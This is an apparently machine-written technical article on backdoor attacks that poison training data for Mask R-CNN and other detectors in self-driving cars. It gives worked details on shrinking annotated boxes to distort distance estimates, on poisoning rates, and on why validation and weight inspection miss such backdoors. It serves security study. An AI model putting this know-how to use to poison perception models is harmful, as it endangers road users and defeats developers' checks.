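# Backdoor attacks by dataset poisoning on instance-segmentation models for self-driving cars

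## Mask R-CNN, its training data and backdoors

In a backdoor attack by dataset poisoning, an attacker alters part of a machine-learning model's training set so that the trained model works normally on ordinary inputs but misbehaves when a chosen pattern or object, called the trigger, appears. In a self-driving car, the target may be an instance-segmentation model, which finds each object in a camera image and gives it a class, a bounding box and its own pixel mask. A poisoned model can outline a vehicle as smaller or larger than it is, give it the wrong class, miss it or report one that is not there.

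Work on backdoors in image models goes back to 2017, but few experiments since then have tested Mask R-CNN, a standard instance-segmentation model. Most use object detectors, which return boxes without masks, or semantic-segmentation models, which give every pixel a class but don't separate objects of the same class. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), a textbook, describes instance segmentation as adding a distinct identity for each object. For a row of parked cars, a semantic-segmentation model marks a single patch of "car" pixels, while an instance-segmentation model returns a separate mask for each car.

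### Boxes and masks in a driving system

Cao, Zou and colleagues (2022), in *Emerging Threats in Deep Learning-Based Autonomous Driving*, distinguish modular driving systems from end-to-end ones. In a modular system, a perception layer recognises and locates objects in the sensor data, and later modules predict trajectories, plan the drive and control the vehicle. An end-to-end system does most of that work with one model, or one group of models, that turns sensor data into a driving decision. Boxes and masks matter most in modular systems, where later modules depend on them for information about the road.

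The box gives an object's position and size, and a tracker can link boxes from frame to frame to estimate speed. The class helps predict how the object will move, since a pedestrian and a lorry move differently. The mask separates the object's pixels from the road behind it, which helps a system decide how much of a lane a parked van blocks, or which laser-scanner points belong to the van.

A camera does not measure distance, so the system has to estimate it, and apparent size is one cue. An object of real height H at distance Z is about fH/Z pixels tall in the image, where f is the focal length in pixels. A module that estimated distance from box height would place a car at twice its true distance if the box were half the correct height. The effect of such an error depends on the rest of the system. Cao and colleagues write that most companies combine cameras with other sensors, though some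 rely primarily on cameras.

### One street image through the network

He, Gkioxari and colleagues (2017) built Mask R-CNN by adding a mask output to Faster R-CNN, a two-stage object detector. Images in Cityscapes, a dataset of street scenes, are 2048 pixels wide and 1024 high.

The backbone, a convolutional network of 50 or 101 layers, converts the image into a feature map, a coarse grid in which each cell holds a list of numbers describing one patch of the scene. The grid has one cell for every 16 pixels in each direction, so it measures 128 by 64. A more accurate variant, the feature pyramid network (FPN), produces several grids at different resolutions, so that the model can use a fine grid for a distant pedestrian and a coarse one for a nearby bus.

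The region proposal network (RPN) then picks out regions likely to contain an object. *Faster R-CNN* (Ren, He and colleagues, 2015) places nine reference boxes, called anchors, at every grid cell, in three sizes and three shapes. A 128 by 64 grid therefore has 73,728 anchors. For each anchor, the RPN outputs a score for "object" against "background" and four numbers that shift and resize the anchor to fit the object better. Mask R-CNN uses the same scheme with five sizes instead of three. At test time, it passes the best 300 or 1,000 proposals to the next stage, depending on the backbone.

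The network then extracts each proposal's features from the grid, but the proposal's edges rarely fall on a grid line. If the left edge of a car lies at pixel 345, it lies at 345/16 = 21.56 on the grid. The older operation, RoIPool, rounds this to 22, or pixel 352, so the features come from seven pixels too far to the right. This shift hardly affects classification but makes the mask inaccurate. He and colleagues replaced RoIPool with RoIAlign, which keeps the fraction and interpolates between neighbouring cells. They credit the change with a relative improvement in mask accuracy of 10% to 50%.

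Three output branches, or heads, work on the features of each proposal:

- The class head outputs a probability for each of K classes and for "background".
- The box head outputs four correction numbers for each class.
- The mask head outputs one small mask for each class, 28 by 28 cells in the FPN version, with a probability in each cell that it belongs to the object.

At test time, the class and box heads first process all proposals. A filtering step (non-maximum suppression) then discards boxes that largely duplicate a higher-scoring one, and the mask head runs on only the 100 highest-scoring boxes that remain. The network takes the mask for the predicted class, stretches it to the size of the predicted box and keeps the cells above 0.5. The mask therefore lies inside the predicted box. If the box covers only the middle of a car, the mask cannot cover the rest, however good the mask head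 is.

### How annotations enter the training

The model learns to reproduce annotations, which are the classes, boxes and masks that people or tools have attached to each training image. Training matches proposals to annotations using intersection over union (IoU), the area that two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. If a car's annotated box measures 100 by 80 pixels, a box of 80 by 80 inside it has an IoU of 6,400/8,000 = 0.8, and a box of 50 by 40 inside it has an IoU of 0.25.

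In the RPN, an anchor counts as an object if its IoU with some annotated box exceeds 0.7, or if no other anchor fits that box better. It counts as background if its IoU with every annotated box is below 0.3, and the remaining anchors are not used in training. For the heads, a proposal counts as an object if its IoU with an annotated box is at least 0.5, and as background otherwise. None of these rules depends on what the pixels show, so a proposal that frames a real car perfectly serves as an example of background if nobody annotated the car.

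For each sampled proposal the heads then minimise one sum of errors:

L = L_cls + L_box + L_mask

He and colleagues took the first two terms from *Fast R-CNN* (Girshick, 2015). The class loss L_cls is −log p, where p is the probability that the class head assigns to the annotated class. If the head assigns a probability of 50% to "car" for an annotated car, the loss is 0.69; at 99%, it is 0.01.

The box loss compares the four outputs of the box head with four targets. If the proposal has its centre at (x_p, y_p), width w_p and height h_p, and the annotated box has centre (x, y), width w and height h, the targets are:

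- t_x = (x − x_p) / w_p and t_y = (y − y_p) / h_p for the centre
- t_w = log(w / w_p) and t_h = log(h / h_p) for the size

If a proposal is 100 pixels wide and 80 high, and the annotated box is 120 wide and 80 high with its centre 10 pixels further right and 4 pixels higher, the targets are 0.1, −0.05, 0.18 and 0. The logarithm makes doubling and halving equal and opposite (0.69 and −0.69), and dividing by the proposal's size means the same targets work for a near bus and a far one. L_box sums a penalty for each of the four errors. The penalty is half the squared error when the error is below 1 and grows linearly beyond that, so one very large error does not dominate the loss.

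Typical corrections are small. In this example, a head that predicted no correction would have a box loss of about 0.02, far less than the class loss of an uncertain detection. *Cascade R-CNN* (2019), a later detector with the same size formula, rescales the targets by their mean and variance before training because of this imbalance.

The mask loss L_mask is the average error over the cells of the mask predicted for the annotated class. Its target is the part of the annotated mask that falls inside the proposal. L_box and L_mask apply only to proposals that count as objects.

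Whoever writes the annotations can therefore influence every term of the loss. Deleting a car's annotation turns its proposals into background examples. Changing its class changes both the class target and which class's mask output is trained on the example. Resizing its box shifts the box-regression targets and can also move proposals across the 0.5 IoU threshold.

### Average precision

The usual score for a detector is average precision (AP). Suppose a test image contains four annotated cars and the model returns four boxes. In order of decreasing confidence, the boxes are correct, correct, wrong and correct. A box is correct if it has an IoU of at least 0.5 with a car that no earlier box has matched. Precision is the share of boxes so far that are correct, and recall is the share of cars found so far. After each box, recall is 0.25, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.75, and precision is 1, 1, 0.67 and 0.75.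 AP is the area under the curve of precision against recall, here 0.25 × 1 + 0.25 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.75, or about 0.69.

That is the box AP; mask AP is calculated the same way, using the overlap of masks instead of boxes. If the last box fits its car but the mask inside it reaches an IoU of only 0.4, mask AP falls to 0.5 while box AP stays at 0.69. Papers usually report either AP50, with the threshold at 0.5 as in this example, or an average over thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95, the convention of the COCO dataset of everyday photographs. They often multiply the result by 100. The mean over classes is called mAP, or also just AP.

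On COCO, the best single model in the main comparison by He and colleagues reached 37.1 mask AP and 39.8 box AP. Their experiments also show that class and mask depend only loosely on each other. A version with one mask shared by all classes scored 29.7 mask AP, against 30.3 for the class-specific original, so a false class need not change an object's outline much.

Street scenes were harder for Mask R-CNN, which reached 26.2 mask AP on the Cityscapes test set after training on the 2,975 finely annotated images. It scored 46.9 for cars, 30.5 for people and 22.8 for trucks, and the training images contain only about 500 trucks. Even a model without a backdoor misses or misdraws many objects, so any claim that a trigger makes objects vanish needs to be judged against that baseline.

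Mask R-CNN, published in 2017, processed about five images a second on the hardware of the time, so a car at 50 km/h would travel almost three metres between images. Partly for this reason, research systems for driving perception in 2026 more often use transformer networks that output a set of masks without a proposal stage, or networks that merge several cameras into a single view of the road from above.

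Mask R-CNN is now used mainly as a reference model and baseline. *Introduction to Computer Vision* still presents it as one of two dominant approaches to instance segmentation, and *A Study on Real-time Object Detection using Deep Learning* (2026), a review, calls Faster R-CNN, the model it is based on, a leading choice for high-accuracy detection, including in autonomous driving. These sources are weak evidence of what production cars run. Newer models also learn from annotated images, so attackers could poison their training data in the same way, but an attack success rate measured on Mask R-CNN may not hold for them.

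### BadNets

*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2019), first presented at a workshop in 2017, sets out the form of attack that most later papers follow. The attacker has two aims. The model must be accurate enough on held-out images for its user to accept it, and its output on any input that contains the trigger must differ from that of an honestly trained model.

The attacker has to put the behaviour into the weights of the existing network, and training on poisoned data is one way to find such weights. Adding a second network to detect the trigger would easily meet both aims, but the user has fixed the architecture and would notice the change.

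In *BadNets*, Gu, Liu and colleagues began with handwritten digits, using a single bright pixel in the corner as a trigger, and then attacked a Faster R-CNN detector for traffic signs. The second experiment is similar to an attack on Mask R-CNN, which has the same proposal stage and the same class and box outputs but also predicts masks. The later journal version contains the fuller experiments.

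They used 8,612 images of US stop, speed-limit and warning signs. In the poisoned copies they pasted a yellow square, a bomb or a flower, each about the size of a Post-it note, onto stop signs and changed the class to "speed limit". The results, in percent:

| Model | Clean accuracy, average of classes | Clean accuracy, speed-limit signs | Triggered stop signs classed as speed limit |
|---|---|---|---|
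| Honest model | 90.0 | 88.3 | not reported |
| Yellow square | 89.3 | 82.9 | 90.3 |
| Bomb | 87.1 | 76.3 | 94.2 |
| Flower | 90.2 | 84.7 | 93.7 |

Clean accuracy is the model's score on images without the trigger. Gu and colleagues conclude from the averages that the poisoned detectors would pass validation, which seems right for the yellow square and the flower. In the bomb experiment, however, the speed-limit class, which received the false annotations, lost 12 points, and a user who compared classes one by one might well have noticed.

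The team also stuck a real yellow Post-it on a stop sign near their office, and the model classified the sign as a speed limit with 95% confidence. This single test shows that a physical trigger can activate a backdoor trained with digitally pasted ones.

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered cases in which the model does what the attacker intended. It is simple to count when a stop sign should change class, but harder when an object should disappear, because the model may miss some objects even without a trigger. In the AP example, the model finds three of the four cars in the clean image. Suppose that with a trigger on each car, it finds only one of those three. Three of the four triggered cars are now missing, which gives an ASR of 75%. But the model had already missed one of them, so the trigger removed two of three, which gives an ASR of 67%. With the first method,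 even a model that ignored the trigger would have an ASR of 25%.

The trigger can also lower accuracy by covering part of the object. In another BadNets experiment, putting the yellow square on the signs reduced the clean sign detector's accuracy from 90.0% to 82.0%. The accuracy of the backdoored detector, trained to give a random wrong class when the square was present, fell to 1.3%. An attack success rate (ASR) is hard to interpret without also testing the trigger on a clean model.

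### Backdoors and adversarial examples

In a backdoor attack, the attacker picks a trigger first, and training on poisoned data then adjusts the model's weights so that it responds to the trigger. Adversarial examples, which are better known and easy to confuse with backdoors, fool an image model without changing its weights. The attacker takes an honestly trained model and searches for a change to the input, often too slight for a person to see, that produces a wrong output.

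Someone who wants to fool an unpoisoned sign detector with stickers must compute a pattern that exploits that particular model. Gu and colleagues poisoned the training data, so they could choose their stickers freely, and the attack succeeded with every sticker they tried. However, the attacker needs access both before training, to poison the data, and later on the road, to put the trigger in view. Choosing a trigger that already occurs in traffic removes the need for access on the road, but the attacker then gives up control over when the attack works.

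The US standards institute NIST (2025) classifies attacks on machine learning partly by the life-cycle stage when they happen. The OECD's summary of that taxonomy separates evasion, which includes adversarial examples, from poisoning, which includes backdoors planted through training data.

### The poisoned set

A poisoned training set consists of clean samples plus modified ones:

D_poisoned = D_clean ∪ { (T(x_i), y′_i) }

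Here x_i is an image, T is the operation that adds the trigger, and y′_i is the annotation that the attacker wants the model to associate with the triggered image. In instance segmentation, an annotation lists a class, a box and a mask for every object in the image. The attacker may falsify a single entry and leave the others unchanged. If y′_i is the original annotation, so that only the image has changed, this is a clean-annotation attack.

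*Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) defines the poisoning rate as the number of poisoned samples divided by the size of the training set. The rate therefore depends on whether the attacker adds images or replaces them. Gu and colleagues added poisoned copies and kept the originals, so adding 10% more images in this way gives a poisoning rate of about 9%. Overwriting 10% of the images gives a rate of 10%.

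The poisoning rate also depends on whether a paper counts images or objects. Cityscapes has about nine cars per training image, so falsifying one car per image in 5% of the images poisons only about 0.6% of the cars. The absolute numbers can be small, since 1% of the training images is 30 images.

### Three ways in

An attacker might compromise a driving company's model through a public dataset, the firm that annotates the company's images, or weights that the company downloads, and each route gives the attacker different powers.

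An attacker who publishes or contributes to a dataset can change only the images and annotations they supply. The developer may add other images, crop and rescale everything, and pick an architecture the attacker has never tried. The developer also controls the training procedure. This attacker is weaker than the one in BadNets, who trains the model. In some of the digit experiments, Gu and colleagues had to change the step size and batch size to make training on the poisoned data converge, which a dataset contributor cannot do.

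An annotation contractor receives the developer's images and returns classes, boxes and masks. A dishonest contractor can therefore falsify the annotations of any image in the set, but ordinarily cannot alter the images to insert a trigger. The contractor has to choose a trigger that already appears in some of them, such as a certain kind of sticker or garment, and falsify the annotations of those scenes. Clean-annotation attacks require access to the images but not to the annotations, so checking the annotator's work does not protect against them.

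An attacker has the most freedom when supplying pretrained weights. The attacker then controls all the data used to train them and the training procedure, and can change individual weights directly, while the developer may never see a poisoned image. Developers have a strong reason to use pretrained weights, because starting from COCO weights raised Mask R-CNN's mask AP on Cityscapes from 26.2 to 32.0 after about an hour of further training.

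A backdoor in a pretrained model has to survive the developer's own training. Gu and colleagues tested this by retraining their backdoored US sign detector on Swedish signs. It scored 74.9% on clean Swedish signs and 61.6% on triggered ones, against 72.7% and 70.2% for a detector pretrained without the backdoor. The backdoor's effect survived but was much weaker. A twentyfold amplification of the neurons that responded to the trigger lowered triggered accuracy to 45.1% and clean accuracy to 68.3%. The test favoured the attacker, because the simulated user froze the convolutional layers, which contain those neurons, and retrained only the layers above them.

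In the years of the BadNets papers, swapping one model file for another was not hard. Of 27 models with a standard description page in the Caffe Model Zoo, a popular repository, 20 listed no checksum for verifying the download. A bug in the Keras library also kept it from checking the checksums it had. These observations are weak evidence about repositories in 2026.

For object detectors, an attacker who controls training may have a large advantage over one who can only poison the data. *BadDet* (2022), which introduced attacks that make objects appear, vanish or change class, reported high success from poisoned data alone. *BadDet+* (2026) found poisoned data alone unreliable in its own comparison, with success that varied by dataset and trigger placement. To address this, *BadDet+* also changed the training loss, which an attacker who supplies model weights can do but one who only contributes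 images or annotations cannot.

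## The 2018 attack that changed the size of detected vehicles

In two conference papers in November 2018, a group at Guangzhou University described what appears to be the first backdoor attack on Mask R-CNN. In *A Security Concern About Deep Learning Models*, Wu, Lin and colleagues (2018) poisoned the training data for the obstacle-recognition part of a self-driving system, which runs on Mask R-CNN. The trigger made the poisoned model change the size of a vehicle's box and mask, and sometimes its confidence in the detection. The model still identified vehicles accurately when the trigger was absent, and the group calls the loss of accuracy in that case slight and imperceptible to users.

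*Generating Misleading Labels in Machine Learning Models* (Lin, Wu and Tang, 2018) reports the same attack at about twice the length and adds an attempt to find the backdoor in the model's weights.

The BadNets experiment changed the stop sign's class but not its bounding box. In the 2018 attack, the system can still detect the vehicle and class it as a vehicle but get its extent wrong.

In their abstracts, the researchers don't identify the trigger, the training set or the poisoning rate, give scores for clean or triggered images, or state whether the vehicles came out larger or smaller. Both reference lists include Cityscapes and two general image collections, ImageNet and PASCAL VOC, so they don't show which images the team used. Lin and colleagues write that the network recognises triggers "in the poisoned dataset", but it is unclear whether they tested it on images it had not seen in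 training. If they didn't, the model may partly have memorised the poisoned cars. The abstracts therefore support the claim that poisoned data can make Mask R-CNN change the size of detected vehicles, but not any estimate of how often or by how much.

Later researchers mostly overlooked the work. In 2024 Springer, the publisher, still listed only one citation for the first paper. *Untargeted Backdoor Attack against Object Detection* (2022) claims to be the first backdoor attack on object detection, and Shahzad, Hanif and colleagues believed their *ShrinkBox* (2025) was the first to target the size of the box. *ODPure* (2026), a defence for object detectors, lists three kinds of attack (misclassification, disappearance and generation), none of which covers a car that keeps its class but gets a box of the wrong size.

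### A worked example with a shrunken annotation

An attacker could produce this effect by resizing the annotations of vehicles that carry the trigger. The example below illustrates this with numbers that do not come from the 2018 experiments, and the Guangzhou team may have altered its data differently.

Suppose a car fills a box 200 pixels wide and 100 high. The attacker puts the trigger on the car and annotates it with a box of 160 by 80 pixels with the same centre. The smaller box lies inside the true one, so their IoU is 12,800/20,000 = 0.64. A proposal that frames the whole car therefore has an IoU above the 0.5 threshold and still counts as an object. Its class target is still "car" and its centre targets are still 0, but both size targets are now log 0.8 = −0.22. After enough such examples, the box head learns to shrink the box's width and height by a fifth when the trigger is present.

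With an annotation of 100 by 50 pixels, the IoU drops to 5,000/20,000 = 0.25, and the same full-size proposal becomes an example of background. It then contributes only a class loss, which lowers the "car" probability of the correct box. Smaller proposals become the examples of a car. For example, a proposal of 140 by 70 pixels has an IoU of 0.51 with the false annotation, so it counts as an object, and its size targets of −0.34 shrink it to 100 by 50.

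The switch happens when the annotation has about 71% of the true width and height, and therefore half the true area. Above that size, the attacker teaches the model to adjust a good proposal incorrectly. Below it, the attacker teaches the model to reject the good proposal and accept a smaller one.

The region proposal network has stricter thresholds. An anchor that fits the whole car has an IoU of 0.64 with the 160 by 80 annotation, and training normally ignores anchors between 0.3 and 0.7. With the 100 by 50 annotation, its IoU falls below 0.3, so it becomes a background example unless no other anchor fits the false box better. The model may then rank the full-size region so low that it never reaches the class and box heads.

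Cheng, Shen and colleagues describe this kind of replacement more generally in *ODSCAN*, a method for finding backdoors in object detectors. SSD, a single-stage detector, generates 8,732 candidate boxes for a small image, and on COCO about eight remain in the output. When a trigger seems to move a box, the model has reclassified the original candidate as background and output another candidate that it previously left out. NIST's *object-detection-feb2023* (2023), a collection of clean and poisoned detectors for a competition in finding backdoors, includes triggers that shift a box sideways, up or down by its own size. The old and new boxes then have an IoU of 0, so the model is not adjusting a well-placed proposal.

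The smaller box may also not fully replace the full-size one. Non-maximum suppression usually treats two boxes of the same class as duplicates if their IoU is above 0.5. A full-size box and a 160 by 80 box on the same car have an IoU of 0.64, so only one is kept. A full-size box and a half-size one have an IoU of only 0.25, so if both score well, the model reports two cars in the same place. If neither scores well, it reports none. Incomplete replacement may explain why Wu and colleagues saw confidence change along with size, though a trigger that hides part of the vehicle could also lower confidence.

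In *Untargeted Backdoor Attack against Object Detection*, the attackers set the width and height of the annotated boxes to 0, so the detector misses the objects instead of changing their size. In Mask R-CNN, every proposal on a car annotated this way would have an IoU of 0 with its annotation.

### From the box to the mask

According to both 2018 abstracts, the mask changed along with the box. In the example, this happens whether or not the attacker edits the mask.

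If the attacker shrinks the annotated mask to fit the 160 by 80 box, the mask target for a full-size proposal covers only the middle 22 or so of the 28 cells in each direction, and the mask head learns to leave the edges of the car empty. If the attacker leaves the mask at full size, the mask head learns the correct outline, but at test time the network fits the mask into the final box, which the box head has already shrunk. This cuts off the front and back of the car. In both cases, the mask can cover at most 64% of the area of the true box.

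With the half-size annotation, full-size proposals no longer train the mask head on that car. Smaller proposals train it instead, and the mask in the resulting box covers at most a quarter of the true box's area.

An attacker who alters only the boxes needs a dataset that stores them separately from the outlines. Cityscapes stores outlines, and training code usually calculates the boxes from them, so an attacker would resize the outline, which would also resize the box.

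### What the error does to distance

The distances in the table assume a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a system that uses a car height of 1.5 m, and a model that reproduces the false annotation exactly. The estimated distance in metres is then 1,500 divided by the height of the box in pixels. The table also includes an enlarged box because it is unknown whether the 2018 experiments enlarged or shrank the boxes.

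| Annotated box (pixels) | IoU with the true box | A full-size proposal counts as | Size targets | Estimated distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 by 125 | 0.64 | car | +0.22 | 12 m |
| 200 by 100 (true) | 1 | car | 0 | 15 m |
| 160 by 80 | 0.64 | car | −0.22 | 18.75 m |
| 100 by 50 | 0.25 | background | none | 30 m |

At 50 km/h, a vehicle reaches a stationary car 15 m ahead in about 1.1 seconds. If a shrunken box made the system estimate the distance at 30 m, it would calculate 2.2 seconds and brake too late. An enlarged box would make it brake too early, which mainly endangers the traffic behind.

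The error would be smaller in systems that estimate distance from the point where a vehicle meets the road. For a camera 1.5 m above a flat road, the lower edge of this car is 100 pixels below the horizon. The half-size box raises that edge by 25 pixels, so the estimate becomes 1,500/75 = 20 m instead of 30 m. A system can also estimate time to collision from how fast a box grows from frame to frame. A box that is always half the correct size grows at the same relative rate as the correct one, so this estimate would not change as long as the trigger works in every frame.

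A laser scanner or radar would give the right distance regardless of the box, but a wrong mask could still cause errors. At 15 m, one pixel covers 1.5 cm, so the half-size mask leaves 75 cm of the car uncovered at each end. A system that used the mask to pick out the car's laser points would assign the points from those ends to something else.

### ShrinkBox

Shahzad and colleagues measured both the shrinking and the resulting distance error, but they used YOLOv9 and YOLOv10, fast detectors that return boxes without masks. They trained the detectors on KITTI, a dataset of street scenes with measured distances. The attack targets driver-assistance systems that use only a camera to warn of collisions.

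They chose each false annotation so that the car would appear 5 m further away. To do this, they fitted the relation

d = k/h + c

between the distance d of a car and the height h of its box, with constants k and c learned from the data. For each poisoned car they calculated d from the true height, added 5 m, solved for the new height and reduced the width by the same percentage. Near cars shrink more than distant ones under this rule. With the camera in the example above, a car at 15 m would go from 100 to 75 pixels, and one at 50 m from 30 to about 27. The trigger was a conspicuous picture of a Pokéball in the middle of the car, 40% as high as its box.

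Mask R-CNN treats a proposal as an object during training if its IoU with an annotated box is at least 0.5, and the false boxes would put some full-size proposals above that threshold and others below it. For the car at 15 m, a full-size proposal would have an IoU of 0.56 with the false box and remain an object. For a car at 10 m, the box would shrink from 150 to 100 pixels, and the IoU of 0.44 would make the full-size proposal background. None of these papers tested whether the backdoor is harder to learn when the same trigger is sometimes paired with a smaller box and sometimes with a background label.

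With a poisoning rate of 4%, the medium-sized YOLOv9 reached an attack success rate of 96%. The poisoning rate is a share of the 14,800 training cars that were suitable for poisoning, so 4% is about 590 cars, or 1.7% of all annotated objects. Shahzad and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the height of the predicted box was closer to the false height than to the true one, so a box that shrank by just over half the intended amount counted as a success. They also left out every car for which no prediction had an IoU of at least 0.6 with the false annotation, so cars that the detector missed do not lower the success rate.

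DECADE, a small network that uses features of the detected box to estimate distance, had a mean error of 1.67 m before the attack and 5.51 m on triggered cars. The 5.51 m error comes from a detector with a poisoning rate of 50%, but all detectors with an attack success rate of at least 95% caused a mean error of 5 m or more. On images without the trigger, the error remained close to that of the clean detectors.

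The team argues that the attack would also go unnoticed in standard benchmarks, because mAP hardly differs between clean and triggered images. However, the team scored the triggered images against the shrunken annotations. The argument holds for a user who tests the model on the attacker's data, but a user with correct annotations would count boxes that are much too small as errors. The difference in mAP was also negligible only at poisoning rates of 5% or more. At 1%, the smallest YOLOv9's AP for cars was 15.3 points lower on triggered images than on clean ones.

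The claim that the altered boxes would escape manual inspection is more plausible. A missing box or a wrong class is easy to spot, but Shahzad and colleagues show an example in which a box with 34% less area still looks reasonable in a crowded scene. They did not report a test with human inspectors.

### Why accuracy on clean images survives

As *DETOUR* (2026), a later attack on object detectors, sets out, a detector learns from the clean and the poisoned data together. It minimises one total:

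L_total = Σ_clean L + Σ_poisoned L

Most of this total comes from clean objects. Suppose that 10 out of 1,000 annotated cars carry the trigger and have boxes at 80% of their true width and height. A model that could not recognise the trigger would have to apply the same size correction to every car. Because the box loss is quadratic for small errors, the best correction would be the average of the targets, 0.01 × (−0.22) = −0.0022. Every box would then be about 0.2% too small, which is too little for a user to notice or an attacker to exploit.

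A model that recognises the trigger can keep the detected size of the 990 clean cars unchanged and shrink that of the other ten, which lowers both parts of the total. The attacker's two aims therefore conflict very little as long as the model can tell clean and triggered images apart.

A model can usually learn to link the trigger to the false annotation, because a pasted trigger looks much the same each time and always comes with a similar false annotation, while cars differ in colour, angle, distance and lighting. The model needs some spare capacity to learn this extra rule. In the ShrinkBox experiments, at a poisoning rate of 1%, or about 150 cars, the attack's success rate was 87.3% on the medium-sized YOLOv10 and 31.3% on the smallest version.

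How strongly training pushes the model to learn the rule also depends on the false annotation. If a car is annotated at 160 by 80 pixels and the model ignores the trigger, the size errors on a full-size proposal add only about 0.05 to the loss. If the car is annotated at half size, 100 by 50, the full-size proposal counts as background, and the class loss is at least 4.6 if the model gives it a 99% probability of being a car. Half-size annotations might therefore need fewer poisoned cars, but they might also reduce clean accuracy more, since they train the model to treat good boxes around real cars as background. Neither 2018 abstract contains the numbers to test this.

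Some loss of clean accuracy is expected, because the model no longer learns the correct box from the poisoned cars, and a clean car with a sticker or lamp that resembles the trigger may set off the backdoor. The loss can be noticeable in the attacked class, as it was with the bomb trigger in BadNets.

Testing on a validation set without triggers cannot reveal the backdoor, because a backdoored model that gives the same outputs as a clean model on those images gets the same score, whatever it does when a trigger appears. Gu and colleagues contrast this with an earlier poisoning attack that made a model misclassify an entire class without any trigger. Validation would have revealed that attack because the errors occurred on ordinary inputs.

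Even adding triggered images to the validation set may not reveal the backdoor. If the developer sets aside part of the poisoned dataset for validation, predictions are scored against the shrunken annotations, and a backdoored model can score higher than a clean one. If the annotations are correct, whether validation reveals the attack depends on the metric. A predicted box of 160 by 80 has an IoU of 0.64 with the true box, so AP50 counts it as correct. Of COCO's ten IoU thresholds, it passes 0.5, 0.55 and 0.6 and fails the other seven. A backdoor could make distances estimated from box height up to 41% too long without lowering AP50, if the confidence scores stayed the same. Comparing the height of each predicted box with the true height would reveal the error.

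### Looking for the backdoor in the weights

Lin and colleagues also visualised the weight matrices of the backdoored Mask R-CNN and tried to modify them, but the backdoor remained hidden. They conclude that users would find it difficult to detect the backdoor or filter it out.

A single failed attempt by the attackers is limited evidence, but the difficulty they describe persisted. In the 2023 competition that used NIST's detectors, participants had 185 models to learn from, roughly half of them poisoned. According to Cheng and colleagues, the best method based on analysing weights reached a ROC-AUC of 0.694, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, although methods that search for the trigger did better. They attribute the weight-based method's low score to the size of the models. The competition's Faster R-CNN detectors had about 44 million parameters, so a backdoor can occupy a small and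 inconspicuous part of them.

It is easier to look for neurons that respond to the trigger, as Gu and colleagues did in their sign detector, but this requires images that contain the trigger. The user of a downloaded model normally does not have such images.

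## BadDet: making objects appear, disappear or change class

The 2018 attack on Mask R-CNN changed the size of detected vehicles. In *BadDet*, Chan, Dong and colleagues (2022) instead changed whether a detector reports an object and which class it assigns. They tested Faster R-CNN, which Mask R-CNN extends, and YOLOv3, a single-stage detector. They assume the attacker publishes a poisoned dataset but has no influence on how the victim trains.

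### Trigger and annotation in each attack

All four attacks use a small chessboard as the trigger, blended into the image at 50% opacity, and "person" as the target class.

| Attack | Where the trigger goes | What happens to the annotations | Poisoning rate | Trigger size (pixels) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generation | A random position in the image | A new "person" box, 30 by 60 pixels, centred on the trigger | 10% | 9 by 9 |
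| Regional misclassification | The top-left corner of every object that is not a person | These objects become "person"; their boxes stay the same | 30% | 29 by 29 |
| Global misclassification | The top-left corner of the image, once | Every object becomes "person"; the boxes stay the same | 30% | 49 by 49 |
| Disappearance | The top-left corner of every person | The people's boxes go; all other boxes stay | 20% | 29 by 29 |

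In the regional attack, each trigger changes the class of a single object, as a sticker on one car might. The global attack uses one trigger to change the class of every object in view. Chan and colleagues give the example of a trigger on a motorway that makes the model classify every object as a person, causing a self-driving car to brake immediately.

### Results

The training images came from COCO and PASCAL VOC, an older set of everyday photographs with 20 classes. Neither is a driving dataset. Each cell below gives the attack success rate (ASR) in percent, followed in brackets by the poisoned model's mAP on clean images at an IoU threshold of 0.5.

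| Attack | Faster R-CNN, VOC | Faster R-CNN, COCO | YOLOv3, VOC | YOLOv3, COCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generation | 98.1 (69.6) | 95.4 (38.6) | 98.3 (78.7) | 95.8 (54.1) |
| Regional misclassification | 88.2 (67.2) | 62.8 (36.1) | 75.7 (74.8) | 59.4 (53.4) |
| Global misclassification | 61.5 (66.4) | 47.4 (35.3) | 75.7 (73.2) | 48.5 (52.4) |
| Disappearance | 67.3 (76.7) | 80.0 (36.9) | 55.3 (78.2) | 57.4 (53.9) |

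The disappearance models were trained on a larger version of VOC, which probably explains why Faster R-CNN scored higher on clean images with that attack than with the others. One of the two identical figures for YOLOv3 on VOC may be a misprint, because according to the text, global misclassification always had a lower ASR than regional misclassification, and the AP for the target class on triggered images falls from 70.5 to 53.0.

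Chan and colleagues report a performance loss of under 10% on clean images compared with clean models. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Detector Collapse*, later repeated three of the attacks at a poisoning rate of 10% and compared the results with a clean model. On COCO, their clean Faster R-CNN scored 58.1 mAP at the same IoU threshold. The score was 57.2 with the generation backdoor, 55.0 with regional misclassification and 52.6 with global misclassification. The original experiments rank the three attacks in the same order.

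The design of Faster R-CNN probably explains why the global attack succeeded less often and did more harm to performance on clean images. The class head receives only the features inside its own proposal, and in the VGG-16 backbone that Chan and colleagues used, each feature depends on a patch of the image just under 200 pixels wide. The trigger in the top-left corner therefore cannot affect how the model classifies an object far from it. In training, such an object is just a car or a dog with the wrong label, so the model learns errors that also appear on clean images. Detection transformers combine information from the whole image, so they should be more vulnerable. In *DETOUR*, a global attack on DETR, a detector of that kind, succeeded in 85% of cases on COCO, which is consistent with this explanation.

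For disappearance, Chan and colleagues count the people for whom the model's confidence fell from above 0.5 to below it, and divide by all people in the test images. In the earlier example of four cars, where the model found three and the trigger removed two of those, this method gives an ASR of 50% instead of 75% or 67%. Objects that the model misses even without the trigger lower the rate.

Lowering the confidence threshold would recover few of the missed people. The vanished boxes had an average confidence below 0.22, compared with more than 0.75 without the trigger, and over 80% of them were below 0.15.

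This attack barely changes overall mAP. For Faster R-CNN on COCO, scored against the correct annotations, the AP for people fell from 56.8 on clean images to 11.2 on triggered ones, while mAP fell only from 36.9 to 36.1. "Person" is one of 80 classes, so its 45.6-point loss alone lowers the mean by only about 0.6. A developer who tested on triggered images with correct annotations could still miss the backdoor by looking only at mAP.

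### Why inventing an object is easier than cancelling one

The generation attack succeeded in at least 95% of cases with half the poisoning rate and about a tenth of the trigger area used in the disappearance attack. Chan and colleagues explain that the model only has to memorise the trigger in a generation attack, while in a disappearance attack it has to use the trigger to offset the features of a person.

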